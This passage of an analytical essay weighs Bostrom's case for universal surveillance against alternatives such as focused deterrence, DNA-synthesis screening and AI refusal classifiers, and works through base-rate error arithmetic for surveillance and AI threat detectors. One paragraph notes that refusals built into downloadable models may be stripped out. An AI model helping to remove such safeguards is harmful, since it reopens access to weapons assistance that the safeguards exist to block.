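| A mass shooting | Often not | No | Often long, and often known to acquaintances | Depends on gun laws | Usually only once it starts | Very few | No, though some attacks will succeed |
| Abuse at home | Weakly | Partly | Little preparation, but the acts recur | No | Often not | Few | Only for the most isolated victims |
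| A street assault | Mostly | Partly | Seldom | No | Often | Some | No |
| Fraud | Partly | Usually, with a refund | Often, in payment records | Partly, since it needs a way to receive money | Often too late | Many | No |
| An insult | Partly | Usually | No | No | Little to intercept | Nearly all | No |

Mass shootings resemble Bostrom's weapon in that many attackers expect to die and nobody can undo what they do, but other people are more likely to know about the plan beforehand. A 2018 FBI study of 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 found that 77 per cent had planned for a week or longer and 56 per cent had revealed their intention to somebody. A protector can learn of many such plans without sensors in every home, if the people who already know have somewhere to report them and someone acts on the reports. But the study included only people who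 went on to attack, so we can't tell from it how many others say similar things and never hurt anyone.

Fraud is the clearest case for repairing harm afterwards. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to a limit. Victims lose much less money when a fraud is missed, though a refund doesn't restore their peace of mind. The rule also gives banks a reason to check for suspicious payments among those they already handle.

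Insults give the least reason to watch everyone. Bostrom's argument covers only acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly reject, and people disagree about what counts as an insult. Preventing every insult would require judging all conversation.

### Why the catastrophic argument doesn't carry over

Stopping only some attempts to use a Type-1 weapon does little good. On Bostrom's assumptions, stopping half of them would cut the risk of devastation by only about 8 per cent. Preventing half of all homicides, by contrast, would save about 229,000 people a year, based on the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's estimate of about 458,000 worldwide in 2021.

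The protector can therefore start with the measures that prevent the most harm for the least intrusion, and then ask whether the remaining harm justifies a camera in every room. Bostrom's protector doesn't have that option, because a single missed attacker could cause a catastrophe.

Ordinary harm is still not small. At the 2021 rate, homicide would take about 2,500 years to kill 1.15 billion people, Bostrom's threshold, but those deaths are happening now, whereas the weapon he imagines may never exist. Someone could argue that ordinary crime is the better reason for universal surveillance. Bostrom partly supports this view, since he thinks less crime would also reduce the need for harsh penalties and let people trust strangers enough to form new kinds of social and economic ties.

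That argument would show that surveillance is beneficial, not that it is necessary, so surveillance has to be compared with other ways of reducing crime. Public cameras reduce crime only modestly, and mostly property crime, which is not encouraging. Nobody has tested anything like Bostrom's wearable tag, which would cover far more of people's lives and might do much better. But an officer alerted by the tag couldn't arrive in time to stop a punch, so the tag would have to prevent sudden violence mainly by deterrence, which can require much less than constant observation.

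### Abuse at home

Abuse at home is the ordinary harm that comes closest to requiring universal observation. Abusers need only their hands, so there is nothing scarce to control, and the violence happens where no bystander can see it. The victim may depend on the abuser for housing, may fear that calling for help will provoke worse abuse, or may be a small child. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has found that fewer than one in five victims of partner abuse tell the police, so most abusers can expect to escape punishment, which weakens deterrence. Abuse leaves some victims with lifelong damage and kills others.

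Abuse in the home, unlike a bombing, usually happens repeatedly, so it can be detected without a sensor in every home even if any single incident would probably go unnoticed. Suppose each incident independently has a one-in-ten chance of being noticed by somebody outside the home, such as a doctor, a teacher or a neighbour. After 20 incidents, the chance that at least one has been noticed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

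On these figures, a victim suffers an average of nine incidents before anyone notices one. If the chance of someone noticing each incident doubles to one in five, the average falls to four. An abuser who isolates the victim can lower that chance. At one in fifty, there would be only about a one-in-three chance of anyone noticing any of 20 incidents. Making abuse easier to notice in the places victims already visit can therefore help a lot. Clinics can ask routine questions in private, and schools can train teachers to recognise the signs. In 2021 British pharmacies began to offer a codeword that victims could use to ask for help without alerting the person beside them.

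An adult victim of domestic abuse knows what is happening, so protecting them depends less on gathering information than on giving them a safe way to report it. A device that the victim controls can provide one. A compulsory camera could do harm if the abuser gained access to it, and some abusers already track their partners through phones and home security systems. A system that automatically reported every incident would also take away the victim's choice of when to leave, and leaving can be dangerous.

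These measures don't reach an infant, or an adult who can't communicate, if nobody outside the home ever sees them. Regular visits would help, but abuse could continue between visits. If the mandate tolerated no failures, the case for a sensor in the home would be strongest for these people. That case covers only homes with such a person, far fewer than all homes, and the sensor would still have to distinguish abuse from rough play and crying.

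### Acting on known offenders

Because domestic abuse recurs, police can learn from one report whom to deal with next. In 1984 the criminologists Lawrence Sherman and Richard Berk published an experiment in which Minneapolis police, called to minor domestic assaults, chose by lottery whether to arrest suspects, advise them or send them away for several hours. Over the next six months, police recorded repeat violence by 10 per cent of those arrested, 19 per cent of those advised and 24 per cent of those sent away. Experiments in other cities gave mixed results, and a later analysis pooling several of them found that arrest had only a modest benefit. Police can deter some abusers once they know of them, but arrest alone doesn't solve the problem.

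Focused deterrence applies the same idea to violent groups. Police identify the gangs behind most of the shootings in a city and call their members to a meeting with prosecutors, social workers and local people. They warn the members that if any of them kills someone, the police will pursue the whole group for every offence they can prove, down to unpaid fines. They also offer help with jobs, housing or treatment to anyone who wants to leave. Unlike a general threat of prison, the warning relies on members putting pressure on one another.

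Boston developed the method in the 1990s, after researchers found that about 1,300 gang members, less than 1 per cent of the city's young people, were linked to at least 60 per cent of its youth homicides. After the programme began, the monthly number of youth homicides fell by 63 per cent. Homicide was also falling in other American cities at the time, so researchers have disagreed about how much of the fall the programme caused.

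In a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which compiles evidence on social policy, Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan (2019) combined 24 evaluations. The average effect was a fall in crime of 0.38 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate. The type of programme made a large difference:

| Programme aimed at | Evaluations | Average effect (standard deviations) |
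| --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs and other violent groups | 12 | 0.66 |
| Individual repeat offenders | 3 | 0.20 |
| Open-air drug markets | 9 | 0.09 |

None of the 24 evaluations assigned places or people to the programme at random, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects, so the true effect is probably below the average. The evidence is still good enough to show that police can reduce serious violence by concentrating on a small number of people.

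With focused deterrence, police may put the wrong people on the list. In 2018 Britain's Information Commissioner found that the London police's database of gang members did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Focused deterrence also does nothing about a lone attacker with no record and no group, so it isn't a reply to Bostrom, though it is a reply to anyone who thinks that preventing street violence requires a camera on every citizen.

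### Protecting targets, and defensive technology

A protector can also make the victim harder to hurt, which requires no knowledge of the attacker. Since the attacks of September 2001, airlines have fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which stop a hijacker nobody suspected. Engine immobilisers prevent a car from starting without the right key, and they don't record where anybody drives. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that making them compulsory cut car theft in the Netherlands by about 40 per cent.

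Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, generalised this approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed "d/acc" (defensive, decentralised and differential acceleration), in which societies would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as those for cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. He distrusts protections that depend on a central authority, because whoever controls the authority can misuse it.

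An imperfect defence can stop an epidemic. If each infected person would infect three others, and better ventilation and masks prevent 70 per cent of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. This works whether the pathogen came from a laboratory or an animal, and no matter who released it. But the defence has to be in place widely and early, and a more contagious pathogen would require preventing a larger share of infections. Nothing comparable would protect a city from a nuclear explosion, so d/acc offers much more against pathogens than against bombs.

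It is also unclear who would pay. Nielsen thinks Buterin's proposal overlaps considerably with Bostrom's differential technological development, and says neither man has solved the problem of aligning markets with this kind of development. An office that filters its air also protects visitors and the people they later meet, none of whom pay for the filter, and markets undersupply such goods. Nielsen favours new financial instruments that would reward people for providing them. He also suggests taxing technologies for the harm they impose on others, possibly including a tax on dangerous AI, but recognises that future harms are harder to tax than present ones.

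### Controlling scarce means

When an attack requires something rare, the protector can watch for that. This has worked best for nuclear weapons, which need fissile material. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them and that no non-state group is believed to have ever had one, which he credits partly to treaties. Nielsen points to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which controls the distribution of plutonium-oxide powder.

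The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert such material from peaceful uses. Operators declare what they hold, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras in the facilities. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month for the material closest to being usable in a weapon, and within about a year for the least sensitive material. This schedule applies Bostrom's question about speed to inspections. Inspectors learn a great deal about nuclear facilities while collecting almost no information about anybody else. The limit is political, since a state can refuse to join the treaty or leave it, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

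#### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialised companies or make on their own machines, is a less perfect equivalent in biology. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls it the point in the chain where control currently has the most leverage, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen uses it. Unlike plutonium, synthetic DNA is cheap, and honest researchers need it every day. A ban would badly damage medicine, so suppliers have to check orders instead.

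Gammack, writing as someone who runs a DNA company, describes the usual procedure for screening orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This reduces customers' privacy, because an order can reveal a trade secret such as an unpublished drug design.

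SecureDNA, a free system from a Swiss foundation, checks orders without reading them. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

1. Software at the supplier cuts the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends the disguised piece to a group of key servers.
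3. The servers apply a secret key without seeing the piece underneath. The supplier's software then removes the disguise, which leaves a code that depends only on the piece and the key.
4. The software sends the codes to a database of codes for dangerous sequences, made with the same key.
5. The database looks for exact matches and answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed record that the check took place.

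The key is needed because there are so few short sequences that someone who could produce codes freely might try them all and decode both the orders and the list of hazards. The servers limit how fast anyone can produce codes, and each holds only a share of the key. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can produce codes together, but one or two shares reveal nothing about the key. The database's operator can see how long an order is and possibly whether it shares parts with other orders. If there is a match, the operator can also see which entry matched.

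Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 sequences made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, about 67 million base pairs (letters of DNA). It flagged 0.91 per cent of the genes and would have denied 0.41 per cent. They investigated the flagged genes and found no random false alarms, because every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. They estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive a first denial. They say that spending $50,000 once on central servers would cover all of the world's DNA synthesis for five years, although suppliers would also need their own computers. By comparison, Bostrom's Panopticon would cost about $1.1 trillion a year at his illustrative price.

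These results come from the system's developers, and "no random false alarms" has a narrow meaning, because the system recognises dangerous sequences without judging whether the person ordering them is dangerous. Well over a third of the denied genes came from close relatives of the listed viruses, not the viruses themselves, and all of the orders may have come from legitimate laboratories. SecureDNA therefore lets a laboratory's biosafety officer approve it to order particular hazards. The system notifies the officer, the head of the laboratory and the institution's legal contact whenever someone uses the approval for a publicly listed hazard. This leaves Bostrom's question of how to distinguish an attack from innocent conduct to someone who already knows the laboratory's work.

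In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) independently reviewed SecureDNA, which they say launched in late 2022. They found a weakness in how its parts identify one another, and the developers fixed it in version 1.1.0. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now lists SecureDNA as a free screening tool that flags matches of 30 base pairs or more.

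#### Who has to screen

Most screening of DNA synthesis orders has been voluntary. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that an industry consortium whose members have all agreed to screen accounts for about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen. The figures are compatible because the first measures DNA and the second counts companies. Gammack calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system" and points out that a company that skips the checks may win the order.

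The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

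The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A Senate bill from January 2026 would close much of that gap. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would make the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. NTI also lists a House bill and wants Congress to merge the two. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that the conditions the United States sets for access to its market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

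Biologists have given the American policy a qualified welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether the standards institute will get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes that companies will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't apply outside the United States or cover the many machines already in use.

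#### Whether partial screening is enough

IFP estimates that screening would meaningfully reduce the risk if about 80 per cent of suppliers did it and outsiders couldn't tell which ones. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, sets similar goals for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

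Screening that stops 80 per cent of attempts would reduce the risk of devastation more if few attackers had the uncommon skill needed to engineer a pathogen. If all 7,700 would-be attackers could use the DNA, Bostrom's assumption implies that the screening would cut the risk by only about 18 per cent. If only ten could, and it would take somewhere between one and ten successful attackers to devastate civilization, the same screening would cut the risk by about 70 per cent. Each scarce requirement therefore makes controlling the others more effective.

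Uncertainty about which suppliers screen may also discourage people who don't fear punishment. Someone willing to die for an attack still wants it to succeed, so a four-in-five chance of being discovered before it begins is a reason to give up or try something easier. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

#### Refusals and customer checks by AI companies

AI companies control a different scarce means, expert advice. A model can decline to help with a weapon, and the company can reserve sensitive assistance for customers whose identity and work it has checked. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added classifiers to Claude Opus 4 that block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with exemptions for vetted users. Such a check covers every conversation on the service, but a model can refuse a request without anyone outside the service learning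 what the user asked. Reporting users to the police is a further step that raises separate problems.

Refusals, like voluntary screening, bind only the companies that adopt them, and anyone who can download and modify a model may be able to remove them. Baum and colleagues propose that developers of AI tools for designing proteins offer the tools only through controlled online services and log hazardous designs, so that DNA suppliers could screen for them. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory DNA screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the letter. Checks on orders for physical DNA would still work where a model had failed to refuse.

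### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom argues that controlling materials fails if too many parts of the economy need them, or if they are already everywhere when somebody discovers the danger. He is right about a weapon made from household goods, and also about abuse at home, street assault and insult, since nobody can ration hands or words. But protectors can still use deterrence, calls for help and work with known offenders against those three harms, and the mandate can tolerate some failures. Only the weapon, which is imaginary for now, leaves them with nothing but observation.

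Engineered pathogens could move from the harms that can be prevented without watching everyone to those that can't. Baum and colleagues think that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but they expect AI tools for protein design to gradually weaken screening by producing dangerous sequences that don't resemble any known hazard. Bostrom also expects some dangerous technologies to be difficult to use at first, so that only specialists could misuse them for several years. Checks on those specialists would then allow time to prepare other defences.

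A protector who relies on scarcity therefore has to estimate how long it will last and use that time to build defenses that don't depend on it. Gronvall's advice fits this approach. She calls screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

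## Counting the errors of a system that watches everyone

If a dangerous technology ever did become available to everyone, a protector who watched everyone would still have to pick out a few plotters among billions of harmless people. Any real system would sometimes pick the wrong people, and four quantities determine how much its mistakes matter:

- The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population searched.
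- The detection rate is the share of real cases that the system flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.

Developers tend to publicise the detection rate, but an officer who receives an alert needs to know the precision. If the base rate is π, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, then:

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

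When false alarms greatly outnumber real cases, the share of alerts that are correct is roughly the base rate divided by the false positive rate. A system that looks for one person in a million needs a false positive rate of about one in a million for even half of its alerts to be correct.

### One would-be destroyer in a million

If one in a million of the world's roughly 8 billion people belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,000 would-be destroyers. A system that flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would catch 7,920 and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are would-be destroyers, would be about 0.1 per cent.

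At Bostrom's ratio of 100 innocent people jailed for each real plotter, the system could flag at most 792,000 innocent people, so its false positive rate could be no higher than about 0.01 per cent. Bostrom also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. The two standards are close, since about 1 per cent of the people jailed at the first ratio would be plotters.

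These figures are for a system that judges each person once, whereas the High-tech Panopticon would judge everyone all the time. If a daily check has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of wrongly flagging someone, the chance that it flags a given innocent person within a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 3.6 per cent, which amounts to nearly 290 million people worldwide. At a daily rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag 31 per cent of humanity. To keep to 100 innocent people per plotter over a whole year, the system could raise no more than one false alarm in about 3.7 million daily checks, or one per person every 10,000 years.

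The errors wouldn't be independent. A farmer who stores fertiliser or a teacher who prepares chemistry lessons would look suspicious on many days, so the false alarms would fall repeatedly on a smaller group of people. The system could learn to ignore farmers, but then a plotter could avoid detection by taking up farming.

Whether 8 million false alarms are too many depends on what follows an alert. In Bostrom's design, an officer can begin by asking the wearer for an explanation. If that usually settled the matter, one person in 1,000 would lose a few minutes, and a state that faced weapons anyone could make might reasonably accept that. It could not reasonably send armed police to 8 million homes. The number of false alarms is therefore not a decisive objection to surveillance against a civilization-ending weapon, but it does mean the state could not treat an alert as proof.

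### What further reviews add and lose

A second review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose an independent reviewer passes on 99 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 7,841 would-be destroyers and 80,000 innocent people, so precision rises to about 9 per cent. Another review of the same quality would leave 7,762 would-be destroyers and 800 innocent people, a precision of 91 per cent.

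Why this works is easier to see with odds. Before any check, the odds that a given person is a would-be destroyer are one to a million. The software is 990 times as likely to flag a real case as an innocent person, so an alert multiplies the odds by 990. The reviewer's agreement multiplies them by another 99, to about one to ten. Enough independent evidence can overcome any base rate, and gathering such evidence is the best hope for a system that watches everyone.

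Independent review is hard to get, however. If one false alarm in ten shows something that would fool anyone who watched the same footage, the reviewer flags 872,000 innocent people instead of 80,000, and precision falls back below 1 per cent. A better check would use different information, such as what the person has bought and whom they have met, but the state would have to learn much more about 8 million innocent people to clear them.

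Each review also discards some real cases, so the number missed rises from 80 to 159 after one review and 238 after two. Under the log-uniform assumption behind Bostrom's estimates, the software alone would cut the Type-1 risk by 51 per cent, compared with 44 per cent after one review and 39 per cent after two. Reviews that spare innocent people therefore reduce some of the protection against catastrophic harms that was meant to justify the system.

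Human reviewers may not tell real threats from false alarms as well as the example assumes. *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening* describes how staff used a checklist for predicting violence in two Swedish emergency psychiatric units. One staff member said that when they knew little about a patient, they might rate the risk as high "just to be safe". Another saw little harm in this, since nobody would mistreat the patient as a result. An officer who expects to be blamed for missing a bomber but not for a wasted visit has the same incentive to rate the risk as high.

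Reviewing the alerts would also be extremely dull. At ten minutes each, 8 million alerts a day would occupy about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, and a world government could afford that many. But if each would-be destroyer set off one alert a year, an officer who reviewed 48 alerts a day would see a real one about once every 35 years. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that alarm fatigue can lead people to ignore true alerts.

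### A commoner harm in a single city

Homicide is far more common than plotting to end civilization. According to a United Nations text that the website Human Progress quotes, the global homicide rate fell from 5.9 victims per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026), which documents the UN's data, explains that the global estimates come from figures governments submit, so their accuracy depends on how well each government counts homicides.

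A city of one million people with a homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000 has 51 homicides a year. If each has a different killer and the city checks every resident once, with the same error rates as before, the system flags 50 of the 51 killers and about 1,000 innocent people, a precision of 5 per cent. After the second review, ten innocent people remain flagged and precision rises to 83 per cent. The last row below shows the same calculation for a harm with 1,000 perpetrators in the city, such as serious assault.

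| Search | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would-be destroyers, whole world | 8,000 | 7,920 | 8 million | 0.1 per cent |
| The same, with a 0.01 per cent false positive rate | 8,000 | 7,920 | 800,000 | 1 per cent |
| Would-be destroyers, after a second review | 8,000 | 7,841 | 80,000 | 9 per cent |
| Killers, city of one million | 51 | 50 | 1,000 | 5 per cent |
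| Killers, after a second review | 51 | 50 | 10 | 83 per cent |
| Serious assailants, city of one million | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 50 per cent |

The same software would be less precise in a city with fewer homicides. Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023) gives a homicide rate of 15 per 100,000 for the Americas in 2021. A city of a million people with that rate would have 150 killers, and 13 per cent of its alerts would be right. If the city had five homicides a year, only 0.5 per cent would be right, so a successful trial in a violent city would be weak evidence that the system would work in a peaceful one.

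The table overstates how well the city's system would work in two ways. With a check every day, the 1,000 false alarms would come daily instead of once a year. And a detection rate of 99 per cent is hardly possible for homicide, because many killings grow out of a quarrel and give no sign until minutes before. If the system identified only ten of the 51 killers in advance, precision would be 1 per cent even with a single check.

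These errors weaken Bostrom's argument most, because watching everyone produces its least reliable alerts about very rare plotters, who are the main reason for doing it. Alerts about common violence are more reliable, but a city can reduce that violence by other means.

### What deployed systems have achieved

Several governments have collected data on whole populations or tried to predict who would be involved in violence, though none has built the Panopticon. Independent evaluators have studied some of these systems.

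#### Bulk telephone records

Starting in late 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected call records in bulk from American telephone companies. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said, and the agency kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

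PCLOB (2014), the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, examined the results with access to classified material. It accepted that the database gave analysts faster answers, a longer history and a wider view of a suspect's network than individual requests to telephone companies would. It then looked for cases where this had mattered. Intelligence agencies had compiled 54 events in which this programme or a separate one aimed at foreigners had "contributed to a success story". Only twelve involved the telephone records, and the Board sorted them by what the records had achieved, counting some cases more than once:

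| What the records did | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Gave investigators quick leads when time was short | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
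| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The one newly identified suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway and that targeted requests could have produced nearly everything else.

Two of the Board's five members dissented from its recommendation to end the programme. A defender can argue that the database was like insurance, because plots are rare and a few years without a success don't prove that it would have missed the next one. A few years is indeed weak evidence, but the same argument could be used to defend any programme, whatever its record. The defender still has to describe an emergency in which the stored records would help and a prompt request to the telephone companies would not.

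In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system that left the records with the companies until the agency had a target. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, the Board found that two of 15 intelligence reports citing the records up to 2019 gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. FCW, a trade publication, reported that the government still obtained more than 434 million call records in 2018 by targeting 11 people, though some were duplicates. The NSA suspended the system in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the rules.

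The Board was much more positive about the programme aimed at foreigners, under which the government can compel American companies to help it monitor targets abroad. E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA* reports that the Board found the programme a strong and effective tool against terrorism. The programme starts with chosen targets, so the base rate among the people it monitors should be far higher than in the general population. The comparison isn't controlled, because this programme also collects what people say, not only whom they call.

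#### Public cameras

*CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* by Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues (2019), the meta-analysis of 76 camera evaluations discussed earlier, included only studies that measured crime before and after the cameras went up and compared it with crime in a similar area without them. The average fall in crime was modest, but crime fell by 37 per cent in car parks and only 12 per cent in residential areas. The evaluations counted crimes rather than alerts, so nobody can work out from them how often operators followed the wrong person.

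#### Chicago's lists of people at risk

In 2013, Chicago's police used arrest records, including who had been arrested alongside homicide victims, to list 426 people at the highest risk of gun violence. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016) by comparing what happened to the people on the list with what happened to similar people who weren't on it.

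People on the list were as likely as the comparison group to be shot or killed, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers were using the list to look for suspects after a crime. Officers had received little guidance on what else to do with the names.

Over the year, 405 people were killed in Chicago, and three of them were among the 426 people on the list. A person on the list was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident. But 423 of the people on the list were not killed, and 402 of the victims were not on it. Later versions scored almost 400,000 people, and the police abandoned the programme in 2019.

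Prediction has since improved. Sara Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a model on the records of almost 644,000 people known to Chicago's police as arrestees or victims. Of the 500 people it rated at highest risk, almost 13 per cent were shot within the next 18 months. That is very good for such a rare event, but about 435 of the 500 were not shot. The researchers proposed using the predictions to offer social services, so a mistake would mean offering help to someone who didn't need it. They did not recommend sending police. The study used existing police records and required no new surveillance.

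Automatic alerts have done less well. Chicago installed microphones across much of the city to detect gunfire, and its inspector general reported in 2021 that police had found evidence of a gun crime after 9.1 per cent of some 50,000 alerts. The alerts may have been right more often than that, since someone can fire a gun and leave no trace. But officers still responded to tens of thousands of alerts and found no evidence of a gun crime.

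### Whether AI that understands context removes the problem

Most of these systems used crude signals, such as a telephone number, a loud noise or an old arrest. A language model can read a whole conversation and recognise a film script or a joke, so it should produce fewer false positives, though not so few that the base rate stops mattering. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, adapted three open models to the task and found that they outperformed older methods such as counting words. Their two best models also led when one kind of text was much rarer than the other.

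*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best published error rates. The researchers, who work for the health technology company Verily, built a filter that looks for mental health crises, including violence towards others. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, it missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms, giving a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.8 per cent. They calculated that if 2 per cent of messages were crises, 72 per cent of the filter's alerts would be correct.

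The same error rates would be useless for finding Bostrom's plotters. A false positive rate of 0.8 per cent would flag about 64 million innocent people, or 8,000 for each real case. The rate was also higher on 794 messages from another company's dataset, where the filter wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the harmless ones. The simulated harmless messages had been easier to classify because they dealt with matters such as appointments and insurance, and none were jokes about murder. The same study tested a filter from OpenAI that raised one false alarm in the simulated set but missed 523 of the 900 crises. Nelson and colleagues concluded that even the best models would produce many false alarms where crises are rare, and that people must check the alerts.

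Precision in real conversations can be much lower. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) audited automatic flags for users' hostility towards chatbots, which is far more common than planned violence. Of the flags that only the moderation software had raised, 8.1 per cent were correct, and in the hate category 1.3 per cent were.

Many tests are also too small to show that a system's error rate is low enough for watching everyone. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a classifier for crises, including imminent harm to others, that its developers checked on 40 Reddit posts, ten in each of four categories. By a statistical rule of thumb, a system that makes no errors on n harmless cases could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 3/n. After a perfect score on 30 harmless posts, the rate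 could therefore still be 10 per cent. Showing that it is no higher than 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 harmless cases without an error, and showing that it is no higher than one in a million would take about 3 million.

A system can score well on a balanced test and still raise mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancer in the gullet, in which several teams' AI systems ranked the images well. But at a realistic base rate, and at the settings needed to miss very few cancers, fewer than 4 per cent of the images flagged by each team's system showed cancer.

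Some of these tests used models that newer ones have overtaken, and models will keep improving, but better reading doesn't help when the deciding fact isn't in the text. Someone who writes that he would like to kill his boss may not know himself whether he means it. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) gave ten models the records of a simulated company and asked them to find employees who posed a threat to it. All ten found both guilty employees, but eight also accused Chris, whom a criminal had tricked over the telephone. His records looked like an accomplice's. At the first stage, the two models that cleared him wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of ordinary activity, which in a city of one million would mean 21,000 people.

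Specialists also make many mistakes, even with much more than text to go on. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* cites a meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues of structured tools for predicting violence. The median precision was about 41 per cent among patients and offenders, roughly a quarter of whom went on to offend. A high-risk rating therefore no more than doubles the odds that someone will offend, whereas the imaginary system above multiplied them by 990.

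It would therefore not be enough for a language model to match the specialists, which is what several studies measure. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) compared how ChatGPT-4o and two trained people used a checklist for terrorist radicalisation. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025) also compared models with experts. Such comparisons can show that a model applies a method consistently, but only following people over time could show whether the method picks out those who attack.

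AI is more promising for sorting threats that somebody has already reported. Riedman, a researcher on school shootings, estimates that American schools receive about 100,000 threats a year, and has tested six language models on scenarios based on real ones. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 were serious. A model with a 99 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate would flag 99 serious threats and about 100 harmless ones, so half of its alerts would be right. If it instead monitored all of the country's 50 million or so pupils to find the same 100 threats, it would flag about 50,000 harmless pupils, and only 0.2 per cent of its alerts would be right. The difference comes from the reports, which raise the base rate 500-fold before the model is used.

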